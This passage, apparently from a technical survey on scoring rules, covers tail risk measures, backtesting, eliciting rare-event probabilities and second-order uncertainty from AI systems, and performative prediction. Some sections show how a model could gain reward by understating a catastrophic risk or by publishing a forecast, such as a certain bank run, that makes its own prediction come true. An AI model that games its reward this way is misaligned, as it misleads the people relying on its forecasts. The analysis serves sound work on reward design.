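The first term scores x only on outcomes above v. With this term alone, a model could avoid most of the loss by reporting a very large v, since few outcomes would then count. The second term removes this incentive. For any fixed x, the two terms together are a quantile loss on a changed scale, with S*(x, y) in place of y. As with other quantile losses, the scale must be increasing, so S*(x, y) must increase with y.

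Squared error does not meet this condition, because it falls as y rises towards x. A designer can often repair a loss by adding a term that depends only on y, which leaves the best x unchanged. This works if the slope of S* in y never falls below a limit that is the same for all reports. Squared error has no such limit when reports are unbounded, but some other Bregman losses do.

The theorem covers the *tail expectile*, an expectile of the worst cases. In the worst 20% of cases, the repair costs 10 with probability 0.25 and 100 with probability 0.75. The 0.9-expectile of that distribution is 96.8, compared with 63.2 for all cases. A model can report 96.8 honestly if it also reports the 80% quantile.

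The construction requires a single outcome that determines both whether a case is among the worst and how bad it is. It does not work for *CoVaR*, which is a quantile of one loss when another loss is extreme, such as a quantile of the financial system's losses when a particular bank is in trouble. CoVaR and the bank's value-at-risk are in general not elicitable as a pair, even though an auditor can check both. Fissler and colleagues leave open how many numbers a tail measure needs when the corresponding feature of the whole distribution is not elicitable alone.

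A designer can also start with a loss and define a risk measure as the report that minimizes its expected value, which makes the measure elicitable by definition. In *Constructing elicitable risk measures*, Ince, Moresco and colleagues (2025) build the loss by multiplying a penalty for the size of an error by a weight that can treat over- and underestimates differently. They give conditions on the penalty and the weight that guarantee useful properties. For example, if the weight depends only on the difference between report and outcome, adding a fixed amount to every outcome adds the same amount to the measured risk. Their method covers all elicitable coherent measures and produces new ones that reward diversification without being fully coherent. None of these measures can be expected shortfall, so a regulator who wants expected shortfall still needs two reports.

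### The dispute over backtesting

Banks *backtest* a risk model by comparing its past forecasts with what happened. Expected shortfall can be backtested, though some people concluded that it couldn't be when Gneiting showed that it is not elicitable. If they had been right, that would have been a serious objection to using it in regulation. Others pointed out that tests already existed, and Acerbi and Székely published more in 2014.

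The two sides were partly talking about different tasks. Ziegel had already written that a bank can test a single method for estimating expected shortfall, but should not use the test's results to rank two methods. *Higher order elicitability* (Ziegel, 2017) explains the distinction in more detail. A traditional backtest checks whether one set of forecasts is consistent with the outcomes. For the pair of value-at-risk and expected shortfall, it can check that a share p of costs are at or below v, and that L(v, y) − e averages to zero. These checks require identification functions but no loss. A comparative backtest compares two sets of forecasts to see which is better, which requires a loss that elicits what the forecasts claim to report.

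A simulation shows why the difference matters. Each day, it draws a mean from a standard normal distribution, then draws the day's profit from a normal distribution with that mean and variance 1. An informed forecaster knows each day's mean, while an uninformed one knows only that profits over all days follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2. Both state correct expected shortfalls for the worst 2.5% of cases, given what they know. The table shows the results of 10,000 simulations of 250 days each, with one forecaster as the bank's own model and the other as the standard model it is compared with.

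| Bank's own model | Passes traditional test | Better than standard model | Undecided | Worse than standard model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 93.6% | 87.2% | 12.8% | 0% |
| Uninformed | 93.8% | 0% | 12.8% | 87.2% |

The traditional test cannot distinguish the two forecasters, because neither makes systematic errors. The comparative test usually identifies the informed forecaster, but it requires a second model to compare against. It also depends on the joint loss, so the critics were right that expected shortfall alone is not enough to rank forecasters, but their objection no longer applies once each forecaster also states a quantile.

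Training a model resembles the comparative test because the loss has to favour a better report over a worse one at each step. Checking that the current reports are correct on average does not rank them against alternatives.

### Features of the extreme tail

Quantiles and expected shortfall describe the tail at a chosen level. Researchers who study extremes also want to know how the tail continues beyond any level. In many heavy-tailed distributions, the chance of exceeding a large cost x shrinks roughly like 1/xᵃ, where a is the *tail index*. Doubling x divides this chance by about 4 if a is 2 and by about 16 if a is 4, so a lower index means a heavier tail.

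A mixture of two such distributions has the tail index of the heavier-tailed one, as long as that one has any weight at all. Suppose belief G has a tail index of 4 and belief F has a tail index of 2, with chances of exceeding x of exactly 1/x⁴ and 1/x² for costs above 1. A mixture with 99.9% of its weight on G and 0.1% on F then has a tail index of 2. At a cost of 10, G still contributes most of the chance of exceeding it, but F contributes ten times as much as G at 100 and a thousand times as much at 1,000.

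Brehmer and Strokorb proved in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (2019) that no loss elicits a feature of this kind. If a loss did elicit the tail index, reporting 4 would have a lower expected loss than reporting 2 under G, and a higher one under F. The difference between the two expected losses changes linearly with the weight on F, so the two reports would tie at some mixture of F and G. But that mixture has a tail index of 2, so reporting 2 would have to be strictly better. The tail index has convex level sets, so it passes Osband's test even though no loss elicits it.

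Adding companion reports makes the variance and expected shortfall elicitable, but not the tail index. Brehmer and Strokorb consider reports of k numbers in which each number is elicitable alone and changes continuously as beliefs mix. They also assume that the numbers can vary independently, at least within some small region. Under these assumptions, no such report can determine the tail index.

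1. Take two beliefs whose reports differ only in the first number. As they mix, the first number passes through every value in between, and the others stay fixed because their level sets are convex.
2. All these mixtures have the same tail index, that of the heavier belief. The first number therefore makes no difference to the tail index over that range. The same argument applies to each of the other numbers, so the tail index is constant over a whole box of reports.
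3. Now take any other belief and mix a tiny amount of it into a belief whose report is in the middle of the box. The report stays in the box, so the tail index doesn't change. The added belief therefore cannot have had a heavier tail.

The box would have to correspond to the heaviest tail of any belief in the class. If the class has no heaviest tail, this is impossible for every k, so the tail index has infinite elicitation complexity. The same argument applies to the worst case, meaning the highest value the outcome can reach, if that value has no upper limit.

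A strictly proper scoring rule elicits the whole distribution, which does determine the tail index. Brehmer and Strokorb show that this offers little protection in practice. Write D(R | B) for the extra expected loss from reporting R when the belief is B, and let M be a mixture with weight λ on F and 1 − λ on G. A proper score cannot make G a better report than M when the belief is M, so

λ × (loss of M under F) + (1 − λ) × (loss of M under G) ≤ λ × (loss of G under F) + (1 − λ) × (loss of G under G).

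The loss of M under F is at least the loss of F under F. Replacing it and rearranging gives

D(M | G) ≤ λ/(1 − λ) × D(G | F).

The penalty for reporting M instead of G shrinks with λ, but M has the heavier tail for every λ above zero. The same inequality also limits the penalty for the more dangerous error, in which a model believes M but reports G and so leaves out the heavy tail. That penalty is at most λ × D(G | F).

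In the example, reporting G under belief F adds 0.307 to the expected log loss. With λ = 0.001, reporting the wrong tail index therefore adds at most 0.00031 in either direction. The same proportional bound holds for every proper score with finite expected losses, including scores designed to emphasise the tail. Taillardat and colleagues found the problem in one such family, and Brehmer and Strokorb later proved that changing the scoring formula cannot remove it.

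The result matters less if nobody needs the tail index itself. Brehmer and Strokorb point out that analysts mostly use it to extrapolate to a high quantile or an expected shortfall, and a designer can elicit those directly. But the result matters a great deal when someone wants to extrapolate a model's report far beyond the losses used to score it in training.

### Scoring only the disasters

After a disaster, people tend to ask who predicted it. If they judge forecasters only on the cases where disaster struck, a forecaster does best by always predicting disaster. Lerch and colleagues named this the *forecaster's dilemma* in 2017.

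This happens for the same reason as when a designer weights squared errors by the actual cost. If a proper loss is multiplied by a weight w(y), the best report is the belief reweighted by w(y). If w is 1 for disasters and 0 otherwise, the best report is what the model would believe if it knew a disaster was coming.

*Threshold-weighted scores* put the weight on the question instead of the outcome. For a reported distribution R, write R(x) for the reported chance of a cost of at most x. The weighted continuous ranked probability score is

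∫ w(x)(R(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx.

For each threshold x, the term in the integral is the Brier score for whether the cost stays at or below x. Setting w to 1 above some level and 0 below it keeps only the questions about high costs, but the forecaster has to answer them in every case, including those where the cost turns out to be low. Each Brier score is proper, so the total is proper too.

The next table applies this to the repair, with thresholds from 50 to 100. The alarmist always predicts a cost of 100, and the optimist always predicts a cost below 50.

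| Forecaster | Average score over repairs that cost 100 | Average score over all repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Honest (15% chance of 100) | 36.1 | 6.4 |
| Alarmist | 0 | 42.5 |
| Optimist | 50.0 | 7.5 |

The alarmist looks perfect when judged only on the expensive repairs but scores by far the worst overall. The optimist scores almost as well as the honest forecaster, and the gap would be smaller if expensive repairs were rarer. A threshold-weighted score therefore removes the incentive to raise false alarms but leaves only a small penalty for ignoring a rare risk.

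With this choice of w, the score is proper but not strictly proper, because it doesn't depend on how the forecaster divides probability among costs below 50. A designer who also wants the forecaster to report those probabilities honestly can give costs below 50 a small positive weight.

### Asking an AI system about rare catastrophes

Suppose a developer asks a model for the chance that a chemical plant will have a major accident this year. The honest answer might be 1 in 1,000, and a tenfold error could lead to a very different decision about safety equipment. The table compares how much such an error adds to the expected loss with how much an error of one percentage point adds in an ordinary forecast.

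| Belief | Report | Added Brier loss | Added log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.00000081 | 0.0014 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.00000081 | 0.00067 |
| 70% | 71% | 0.0001 | 0.00024 |

Suppose a model believes an accident has a 0.1% chance of happening but reports 0.01%. The Brier score penalises this less than a hundredth as much as reporting 71% instead of 70%. If another part of the reward gave the model a bonus of one millionth of a point for a reassuring answer, it would earn more reward by understating the risk. The log score is much better here, because it responds to the ratio between probabilities rather than the difference. It penalises the tenfold understatement about six times as much as reporting 71% instead of 70%.

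Multiplying the Brier score by a million would make its penalty larger than the bonus, but it would also multiply the random variation by a million. Suppose the true accident rate is 1 in 1,000, and one model reports this rate while another reports 1 in 10,000. For the honest report's average advantage to be twice its standard error, the developer needs about 20,000 independent cases under the Brier score and about 11,000 under the log score. In a sample of 1,000 cases, there is a 37% chance of no accidents, in which case the model that reported 1 in 10,000 scores better under either rule.

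The main obstacle is that there are too few accidents, and no formula can make up for that. Among 20,000 plants, about 20 would have an accident at a rate of 1 in 1,000, and about 2 at a rate of 1 in 10,000, so the two rates are easy to tell apart. Among 1,000 plants, the expected numbers are 1 and 0.1, which are too small to distinguish the rates reliably. Brehmer and Strokorb similarly warn that, for elicitable features in general, realistic samples may be too small to compare forecasts if scores vary too much from case to case.

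Evidence suggests that the tails of language models' ranges are too thin, even at levels that are easy to test. In Qin and Andriushchenko's test, even the best model's 90% ranges missed about 21% of outcomes. The test had 1,000 questions, which is enough to reveal errors in chances of 1 in 20 but far too few for chances of 1 in 1,000, where we would expect only one event if the reports were honest.

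The answer format can also make an honest report impossible. Suppose a model believes a risk is 1 in 1,000 but has to answer in whole percentages. Under the Brier score, its best report is 0%, which means no risk. Under the log score, 0% could bring an infinite loss, so its best report is 1%, ten times what it believes. A developer can avoid both errors by asking for odds, such as "1 in how many?"

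No reward can elicit a model's belief about how heavy the tail of possible losses is. The developer can instead ask for the chance that losses exceed one million, ten million and a hundred million, and score each answer separately. The first answer will usually have the most data behind it. A reward can also elicit the 99% quantile together with the expected shortfall, although only about 1 outcome in 100 shows how bad the worst cases are.

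A developer can sometimes divide a rare event into more common ones. Suppose a tank overflows only if a pump fails, which has a 1 in 100 chance, and the alarm then fails too, which has another 1 in 100 chance. Testing a report of 1 in 10,000 for the overflow itself would take tens of thousands of cases. The developer can instead score the model's forecasts of pump failures in normal operation and of alarm failures in drills where someone switches off the pump. A few thousand cases of each would be informative. The product of the two chances is right only if the alarm fails as often in real emergencies as in drills. If a power cut can disable both the pump and the alarm, the product would be far too low.

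## Uncertainty about one's own probabilities

A reward that depends on one outcome can elicit the probability a model gives to an event, but not how sure the model is of that probability. If the reward can depend on two outcomes of the same process, it can elicit some of the model's uncertainty about that probability.

Suppose one model is certain that a coin is fair. Another assigns a 50% chance to the coin having two heads and a 50% chance to it having two tails. Both models should give a 50% chance of heads on the next toss. But seeing a practice toss before a bet wouldn't help the first model, while it would show the second how every later toss will land.

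A *second-order belief* is a distribution over probabilities. Here the probability is the coin's bias, its chance of landing heads. The first model is certain that the bias is 0.5, while the second gives equal weight to 0 and 1. Uncertainty about the bias is *epistemic*, because more information could remove it. *Aleatoric* uncertainty is the randomness that would remain even if the model knew the bias. The first model's uncertainty is entirely aleatoric, and the second's is entirely epistemic.

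### Why one outcome is not enough

Let r be any report at all, whether a number, a whole second-order distribution or a paragraph of text. Suppose its loss is L(r, 1) if the coin lands heads and L(r, 0) if it lands tails. If the bias is p, the expected loss is p·L(r, 1) + (1 − p)·L(r, 0). Averaging over the model's second-order belief gives

m·L(r, 1) + (1 − m)·L(r, 0),

where m is the mean of p. Nothing else about the second-order belief affects the expected loss. The two models therefore have the same best reports under every possible reward. The argument also works for more than two outcomes, because expected loss is always linear in the probabilities.

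Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) define a *second-order scoring rule* as

S(R, Q) = E[L(R, Y)], with p drawn from Q and then Y drawn from p,

where Q is the believed second-order distribution and R is the reported one. The rule is proper if R = Q always has the lowest expected loss, and strictly proper if no other report ties with it. The calculation above shows that no strictly proper rule exists, since every report with the best expected loss for one belief also has it for any other belief with the same mean.

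Their own theorem for classification takes a different route. It says that a loss cannot give a proper rule if it meets either of two conditions:

- The loss changes almost continuously with the report, and one report scores better than another exactly when its mean gives a higher probability to the actual outcome.
- For some outcome, a report scores better than another even though its mean gives that outcome a lower probability, and a further condition on the other outcomes holds. With two outcomes, this implies that the first report scores better whatever happens, so no belief could make the second one best.

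The first part is too strong. The squared error of the report's mean, (mean of R − y)², meets the first condition and is proper, but it is not strictly proper because it ignores the spread of R. Still, no such loss gives a reason to report the spread honestly.

### Methods that train on one outcome anyway

Several methods train a network to output a second-order distribution directly. *Evidential deep learning*, *prior networks* and *posterior networks* do this for classification, usually with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities. *Deep evidential regression* does it for numerical outcomes, with a distribution over normal distributions.

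Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) examined the losses used in the classification methods and required that, as the number of observations grows, the reported uncertainty should fall on average and the report should converge to certainty about the true probability.

One common loss draws a probability p from the report R and averages its loss. With squared error, this gives

E[(p − y)²] = (mean of R − y)² + variance of R.

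Any spread in the report adds to the loss whatever happens, so the best report puts all its probability on a single value. After three heads in four tosses, it puts all of it on a bias of 0.75, exactly as it would after 3,000 heads in 4,000.

To prevent this, developers add a penalty for moving away from a uniform distribution, multiplied by a constant λ. But the designer's choice of λ then determines how uncertain the report is. With squared error and the standard penalty (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), the best report for a coin with true bias p*, even after unlimited tosses, has a density proportional to

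exp(−(p − p*)²/λ).

For small λ and a bias not close to 0 or 1, this is nearly a normal distribution with standard deviation √(λ/2). If λ is 0.02, the standard deviation is 0.1, so a model that has seen a million tosses of a fair coin should still report that the bias could easily be 0.4 or 0.6.

Bengs and colleagues proved that the loss fails their requirements if λ is too large or too small, but left open whether some values in between might work. For squared error with this penalty, the formula shows that those values fail too, because the spread never falls to zero when λ is above zero.

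If the penalty applies once to the whole dataset instead of to every example, the reported uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate but still depends on λ. In the paper's simulation of 100 tosses of a fair coin, the entropy of the best report was 0 at λ = 0.00001, 6.5 at λ = 0.1 and 9.7 at λ = 10. A uniform distribution has an entropy of about 10.

Minimising the loss with the log score, a single penalty and λ = 1 gives the ordinary Bayesian posterior for a uniform prior. This is a legitimate way to compute a second-order belief, but the designer has supplied the prior. Bengs and colleagues conclude that learning about epistemic uncertainty has to be Bayesian and needs a prior. Their results concern losses that compare a report with one outcome at a time. They don't show that networks lack second-order beliefs, or that no other method can estimate them.

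### What a second outcome adds

Two tosses of the same coin distinguish the two models.

| | Coin is fair | Coin has two heads or two tails |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of heads on one toss | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of heads on both tosses | 25% | 50% |
| Chance that the tosses match | 50% | 100% |
| Expected half squared difference | 0.25 | 0 |

If the bias is p, the chance of two heads is p². Averaged over the second-order belief, this is

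E[p²] = m² + variance of p.

A designer can therefore ask for the chance of heads on one toss and the chance of heads on both, score each answer with the Brier score, and compute the variance of p. For the fair coin the variance is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, and for the other coin it is 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25. *Multi-Observation Elicitation* credits a 2015 paper by Frongillo and co-authors with the idea of flipping a coin twice to learn how confident someone is about its bias.

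Scoring a report by its squared error against half the squared difference between two independent outcomes elicits the variance, as an earlier section explained. When the coin's bias p is uncertain, both tosses share the same p, so this method elicits only the aleatoric part of the variance, E[p(1 − p)]. The total variance of one toss is m(1 − m), where m is the mean of p, and it equals 0.25 for both models. Subtracting the aleatoric part from the total leaves the variance of p.

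With n tosses of a coin whose bias is p, the expected reward depends only on the model's means for p, p² and so on up to pⁿ, so each further toss adds one moment. For example, one model might consider every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely, while another gives equal chances to about 0.21 and 0.79. Distinguishing these beliefs takes at least four tosses. No fixed number of tosses can elicit every second-order belief in full.

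When the feature concerns an ordinary belief, using more outcomes in the loss can also reduce how many numbers must be reported. For the fourth central moment, four numbers are enough with one outcome, three with two outcomes, and one with four outcomes. But *Multi-Observation Elicitation* gives a smooth feature of beliefs about three possible outcomes that no single smoothly varying reported number can determine, no matter how many outcomes the loss uses.

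If a second outcome is unavailable, a designer can sometimes use the outcome of a similar case instead. The same paper simulated this by sorting cases by their input and pairing neighbours. In the simulation, the mean followed a wave while the variance stayed constant. Given enough data, using these pairs to fit a straight line to the variance worked much better than fitting separate lines to the mean and the mean square. But if two paired cases have different means, half the squared difference between their outcomes overstates the variance, on average, by half the square of the gap between those means.

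### Training on pairs of answers

In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) trained models to estimate the uncertainty in their own probabilities. They collected two independent answers to each question and trained the model to predict the first from the question alone, then the second from the question and the first answer. The loss is the log score for the pair. If the model's probabilities already match how people answer, seeing one person's answer won't help it predict another's. If they don't match, the model can improve its second prediction by using the first answer, which is called "cheating".

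Johnson and colleagues' theorem concerns groups of questions that a model cannot tell apart. In the coin example, the group might contain equal numbers of two-headed and two-tailed coins. A calibrated model predicts the group's average, 50% heads. A *second-order calibrated* model also correctly reports how much the true probabilities vary within the group. They proved that second-order calibration is equivalent to being calibrated at predicting pairs of independent answers.

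The reason is the formula for two tosses. Write P(y) for the model's probability of answer y, and P(y | y) for its probability of y after seeing y as the first answer. Within a group, the average chance that both answers are y is the average squared probability of y. The variance of the true probability is therefore

P(y) × [P(y | y) − P(y)].

For the fair coin it is 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0, and for the other coin it is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25.

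For a calibrated model, this variance is also the average squared error of its probability. If such a model gives many coins a 50% chance of heads and reports a variance of 0.0005, at least 95% of those coins have a true chance of heads between 40% and 60%. For yes-or-no questions, a developer can get similar ranges from a badly calibrated model by correcting its variances with a separate set of paired answers. The paper's example used a million pairs.

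The ratio P(y)/P(y | y) gives a limit on how often a model invents answers. Let p be the true probability of y for a random question in the group, and let s be the share of questions for which p is above zero. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives (E[p])² ≤ s·E[p²], so

s ≥ (E[p])²/E[p²] = P(y)/P(y | y).

If the ratio is 0.95, then at most 5% of the questions in the group are ones to which people would never answer y.

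### How well paired training worked

Johnson and colleagues tested the method on photographs from ten categories, with each photograph labelled by more than 50 people. They trained networks on two random labels per photograph to predict the share of people who chose each label. This setup let them compare a network's reported variance with its actual squared error. SNGP in the table is a type of network designed to give more cautious predictions for unfamiliar inputs.

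| Method | Reported variance | Actual squared error | Calibration error of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat all uncertainty as epistemic | 0.142 | 0.065 | 0.076 |
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.039 |
| Evidential deep learning | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.377 |
| SNGP | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.048 |
| Pairs, ordinary network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.018 |
| Pairs, SNGP | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.009 |

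Paired training gave SNGP a much better estimate of its error without changing its accuracy of 94.9%. In a harder version of the test, the researchers added more categories and scrambled the middle of each photograph. The ensemble's actual error rose to 0.148, but its reported variance stayed at 0.014 because its networks agreed even when they were wrong. The paired SNGP network's reported variance was 0.153, and its actual error was 0.150.

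They also trained a small language model to make true statements about the digits of π, such as naming a digit or saying that it was even. The model had learned the early digits but not the later ones. For digit 2,506, it gave the statement "That's an even number" a probability of 2.5%, which rose to 4.8% when its input included the same statement as a first answer. The ratio of the first probability to the second was 0.53. For a statement that spelled out "seven", the ratio was 0.09. These ratios are close to 0.5 and 0.1, the probabilities that a model should give to "even" and "seven" if it hasn't learned the digit. The statements' probabilities were low partly because there are many ways to phrase a true statement, and the ratio corrects for this.

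Filtering by this ratio left fewer false statements than filtering by probability or by how often sampled answers agreed in meaning. In theory the ratio cannot exceed 1, and it usually didn't. But the model was not perfectly calibrated, so some ratios were above 1, and a few exceeded 10,000, typically when the first answer was malformed. The researchers therefore also rejected answers whose ratio was far above 1.

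In another experiment, a model learned to cross a grid from experts who always knew which part of a frozen lake was unsafe. The model could see the unsafe part only half the time. Copying the experts would make it cross the lake at random when it couldn't see the unsafe part. With the ratio as a filter, the model crossed the lake when it could see the unsafe part and went around when it couldn't.

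### The two answers must be independent

A developer cannot make a pair by copying one answer, because if every toss appears twice, a fair coin always gives matching pairs, just like a coin with two heads or two tails. Foglia, Bobbia and colleagues (2025) proved in *Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?* that a calibrated model trained on copied answers recovers only the total uncertainty.

They also extended paired training to numerical answers. The variance of a calibrated prediction is the sum of an aleatoric and an epistemic part:

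total variance = average variance within each case + variance of the means across cases.

Here the cases are those the model cannot tell apart. When the two answers are independent, their predicted covariance equals the second term. A developer can estimate this covariance by sampling a first answer, feeding it back to the model and seeing how the model's prediction of the second answer changes.

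Many experiments already record repeated measurements. Foglia and colleagues trained a network on the forces on a wing in a wind tunnel at speeds from 7.3 to 14.1 metres per second, then tested it at 4.7. The average size of the covariance was about 12 times as large at the new speed, although it varied a lot between training runs. In a study of drone noise, the covariance was 139% higher than in training when they held out all the data for two-blade rotors, and 49% higher when they held out three-blade rotors. In the three-blade test, the network had trained on rotors with both fewer and more blades, and its predictions were more accurate than in the two-blade test.

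These results are encouraging, but the theorem does not cover them. It assumes a calibrated model, and a model that is calibrated on familiar conditions may not be calibrated at a new wind speed or for a new rotor.

Independence can also fail when the answers come from two people. If both annotators look up the same website, their answers may match more often than independent answers would, and the model will appear to know less than it does. A misconception shared by nearly everyone makes the model appear to know more than it does. A model that has learned exactly how often people repeat the misconception has no epistemic uncertainty about what people will say, even though most of the answers are false.

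A second answer adds nothing when a question has one fixed answer that every expert knows. All of the model's uncertainty about such a question is epistemic, and the confidence rewards described in the section on stated confidence already elicit it. Pairs of answers are most useful when several answers are possible and a developer can collect more than one.

### Checking second-order reports with single outcomes

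*Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, 2026) proposed a test called *epistemic calibration* that uses only one outcome per case. The test groups cases for which a model reported the same second-order distribution. The model passes if the share of positive outcomes in each group equals the mean of that group's distribution.

Hoarau gives an equivalent condition that appears to test the spread as well: the average squared distance between the reported probabilities and the true rate must equal the variance of the report. But if the true rate is t and a probability p is drawn from the report,

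E[(t − p)²] = (t − mean)² + variance of p.

The variance appears on both sides of Hoarau's condition and cancels, so the condition only requires the mean to be right. A model that reports "the bias is either 0 or 1" for every fair coin therefore satisfies it. The same model would fail second-order calibration in the sense of Johnson and colleagues, because its report implies that two tosses of the same coin always match, when they match only half the time.

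According to Hoarau's impossibility theorem, if a model is epistemically calibrated, the spread of its report adds no information about the outcome beyond the mean. Among cases with the same mean, those with a wide spread turn out positive as often as those with a narrow one, so the spread cannot show whether the mean is too high or too low.

The test can still reveal errors that ordinary calibration misses. Suppose a model's average forecast is 50% in two sets of cases, with a narrow spread in one and a wide spread in the other. If the event happens 40% of the time in the first set and 60% in the second, the errors cancel when cases are grouped by mean but not when they are grouped by the whole report. Hoarau found that, on image classification, two methods that randomly switch off parts of a network did well on this test, while random forests did worst among the methods designed to report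 this kind of variance.

### Beliefs that are sets of probabilities

A second-order belief assigns weights to possible probabilities. Some forecasters may be unwilling to assign those weights. If several weather stations give different chances of rain, a forecaster might say only that the chance is between 50% and 70%. This is an *imprecise* belief, represented by a set of distributions with no weights on them.

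An imprecise forecaster, who has a range of probabilities instead of a single one, may not know which report is best. Under the Brier score, reporting a 50% chance of rain has an expected loss of 0.25 whatever the true chance is. Reporting 70% has an expected loss of 0.29 if the chance is 50%, and 0.21 if the chance is 70%. If the forecaster's range includes both of these chances, neither report is better across the whole range.

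Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* (2011; full version 2012) that no real-valued score is strictly proper for forecasts that give a range from a lower to an upper probability.

It is hard to give a forecaster a reason to report a range of probabilities for a single event. Suppose the designer uses the Brier score as the loss for a single probability and adds losses for ranges. The range from 50% to 70% might have a loss of 0.20 if it rains and 0.40 if it stays dry. A forecast of about 55% also has a loss of 0.20 if it rains, but only 0.31 if it stays dry. The single number is never worse than the range and sometimes better, so the forecaster has no reason to report the range.

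The designer could lower the loss for reporting the range on dry days to 0.25. But then a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is exactly 55% would do better by reporting the range, so the score would no longer elicit honest reports of precise beliefs. The same dilemma arises for any continuous, strictly proper loss and any range.

The theorem matters in philosophy too. Jim Joyce has argued that accuracy makes beliefs rational and that sets of probabilities can represent rational beliefs. In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use a slightly more general version of the theorem to argue that the two claims are incompatible.

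One way around the theorem is to give up single-number scores. *Forecasting with imprecise probabilities* (2013), a mathematical summary of the 2012 paper, notes that a strictly proper *lexicographic* score exists. Such a score has several parts in order of priority, and later parts only break ties. Standard training methods need a single number to optimise, so they cannot use this score directly.

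Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, instead involve the person who will use the forecast. This user has a rule for turning a set of probabilities into a decision, such as averaging them or preparing for the worst. When the user and the forecaster don't communicate, Singh and colleagues recover the earlier impossibility results. If the user reveals the exact rule, the forecaster can tailor the report to it. But they show that a randomised score can be strictly proper for imprecise forecasts if the user reveals only the odds of using each rule.

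For example, suppose a forecaster reports a range for the chance of rain, and a coin toss then decides whether the user will act on its lower or upper end. The Brier score applies to whichever end the coin selects. A forecaster who adopts the user's rule will judge the lower end as if the chance of rain were 50% and the upper end as if it were 70%, so reporting the true range of 50% to 70% is the only best choice.

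This depends on the forecaster adopting the rule. Reporting a range of 50% to 70% gives an average loss of 0.17 if it rains and 0.37 if it stays dry. Reporting 60% for both ends gives 0.16 and 0.36, which is lower in both cases. A network trained to maximise its average reward would therefore learn to report 60%. Once averaged over the coin toss, the randomised score is an ordinary score, so the original impossibility result applies to it.

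## When training breaks the theory's assumptions

A proper reward makes honest reporting the best strategy only if someone observes the true outcome, the report cannot affect it, and nothing else of value depends on the report. Training often breaks these conditions, and the report that scores best can then be far from the truth. In the first example below, a forecaster does best by predicting a bank run that its own forecast makes likely. Designers can fix many of these failures, but they need to know which condition has failed.

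### When the report changes the outcome

Suppose a newspaper's AI publishes the chance that a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give an example in which a published chance p leads to a true chance of

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

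They count a forecast p as honest if it is still right after publication, meaning that f(p) = p. Such a forecast is a *fixed point*. The fixed points here are 10%, 60% and 90%.

If the true chance is q, the expected Brier loss is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Normally the forecaster controls only the first term. Here q depends on p, so the forecaster can also reduce the second term by making the outcome more predictable.

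| Published chance of a run | True chance after publication | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The highest-scoring report is that a run is certain. It overstates the risk by 5.4 percentage points, but it makes a run so likely that the outcome is easy to predict. An honest forecast of 10% would have left the bank fairly safe. Even under the log score, the highest-scoring report is about 97%, which leads to a true chance of 94%.

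Researchers call this problem *performative prediction*. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that John McCarthy explicitly assumed in 1956 that it would not arise.

The size of the error depends on how strongly the report affects the outcome. Unless the best report is 0% or 100%, setting the slope of the expected Brier loss to zero gives

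p − q = f′(p)(p − 0.5),

where f′(p) is how much the true chance rises per unit increase in the report. Suppose 70% is the honest forecast and f′ is always 0.2. The best report is then 76.7%, with a true chance of 71.3%. With this much influence, the report can never be more than 10 points away from the true chance.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper score can favour a dishonest report, even when there is only one fixed point and changing the report changes the true chance by a smaller amount. Under mild assumptions about how the influence varies, the best report is almost never honest unless it gives some outcome zero probability. They also simulated forecasts of five outcomes under the Brier score, with 948 randomly chosen forms of influence. On average, the best report was 0.10 from the true probabilities, measured as the square root of the summed squared errors,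 and 0.15 from the fixed point.

For yes-or-no events, a different score can make the error as small as the designer likes. If g(p) is the expected reward for an honest report of p when the report has no influence, the error under influence is f′(p)·g′(p)/g″(p). Choosing g′(p) = e^(100p) makes this f′(p)/100, so the error is at most one percentage point if f′ is never above 1. But the incentive to be accurate is then about 17 million times as strong near a probability of 2/3 as near 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any score with such a guarantee has incentives that vary exponentially. With three or more outcomes, no score can make the error arbitrarily small for a given amount of influence.

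This score still favours one fixed point over another. In the bank example, it would favour a forecast near 90%. The designer can reverse the score to favour 10%, but only if they know which outcome they want to avoid.

A safer approach is to hold the true chance fixed while improving the report, then update the true chance and repeat. In the bank example, each new forecast equals the true chance that resulted from the previous one. A forecast that starts at 50% falls to 10%, and one that starts at 70% rises to 90%. Both end up matching the true chance, and the method doesn't steer forecasts toward making the world predictable, but the starting point still determines whether the bank is likely to fail.

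Ordinary training on historical data also keeps the outcomes fixed, but reinforcement learning on live forecasts rewards each published report according to an outcome that the report helped cause. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, warns that even a model trained only on historical data might start to influence outcomes after release, for example if it had learned to search for the forecast that would score best.

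### Audits and competing forecasters

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds an audit that penalises forecasters for misreporting. Suppose the true chance was 70% before publication, each extra point in the report raises it by 0.2 points, and the expected penalty is C times the squared distance between the report and 70%. Under the Brier score, the best report is

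0.7 + 0.08/(2C + 1.2).

Without an audit this is 76.7%. With C = 10 it is 70.4%, and it approaches 70% as C grows but never reaches it. The direction of the error depends on the kind of influence. If a confident forecast makes the result less certain, perhaps because a candidate's supporters stay home when victory looks assured, the best report is less extreme than the truth.

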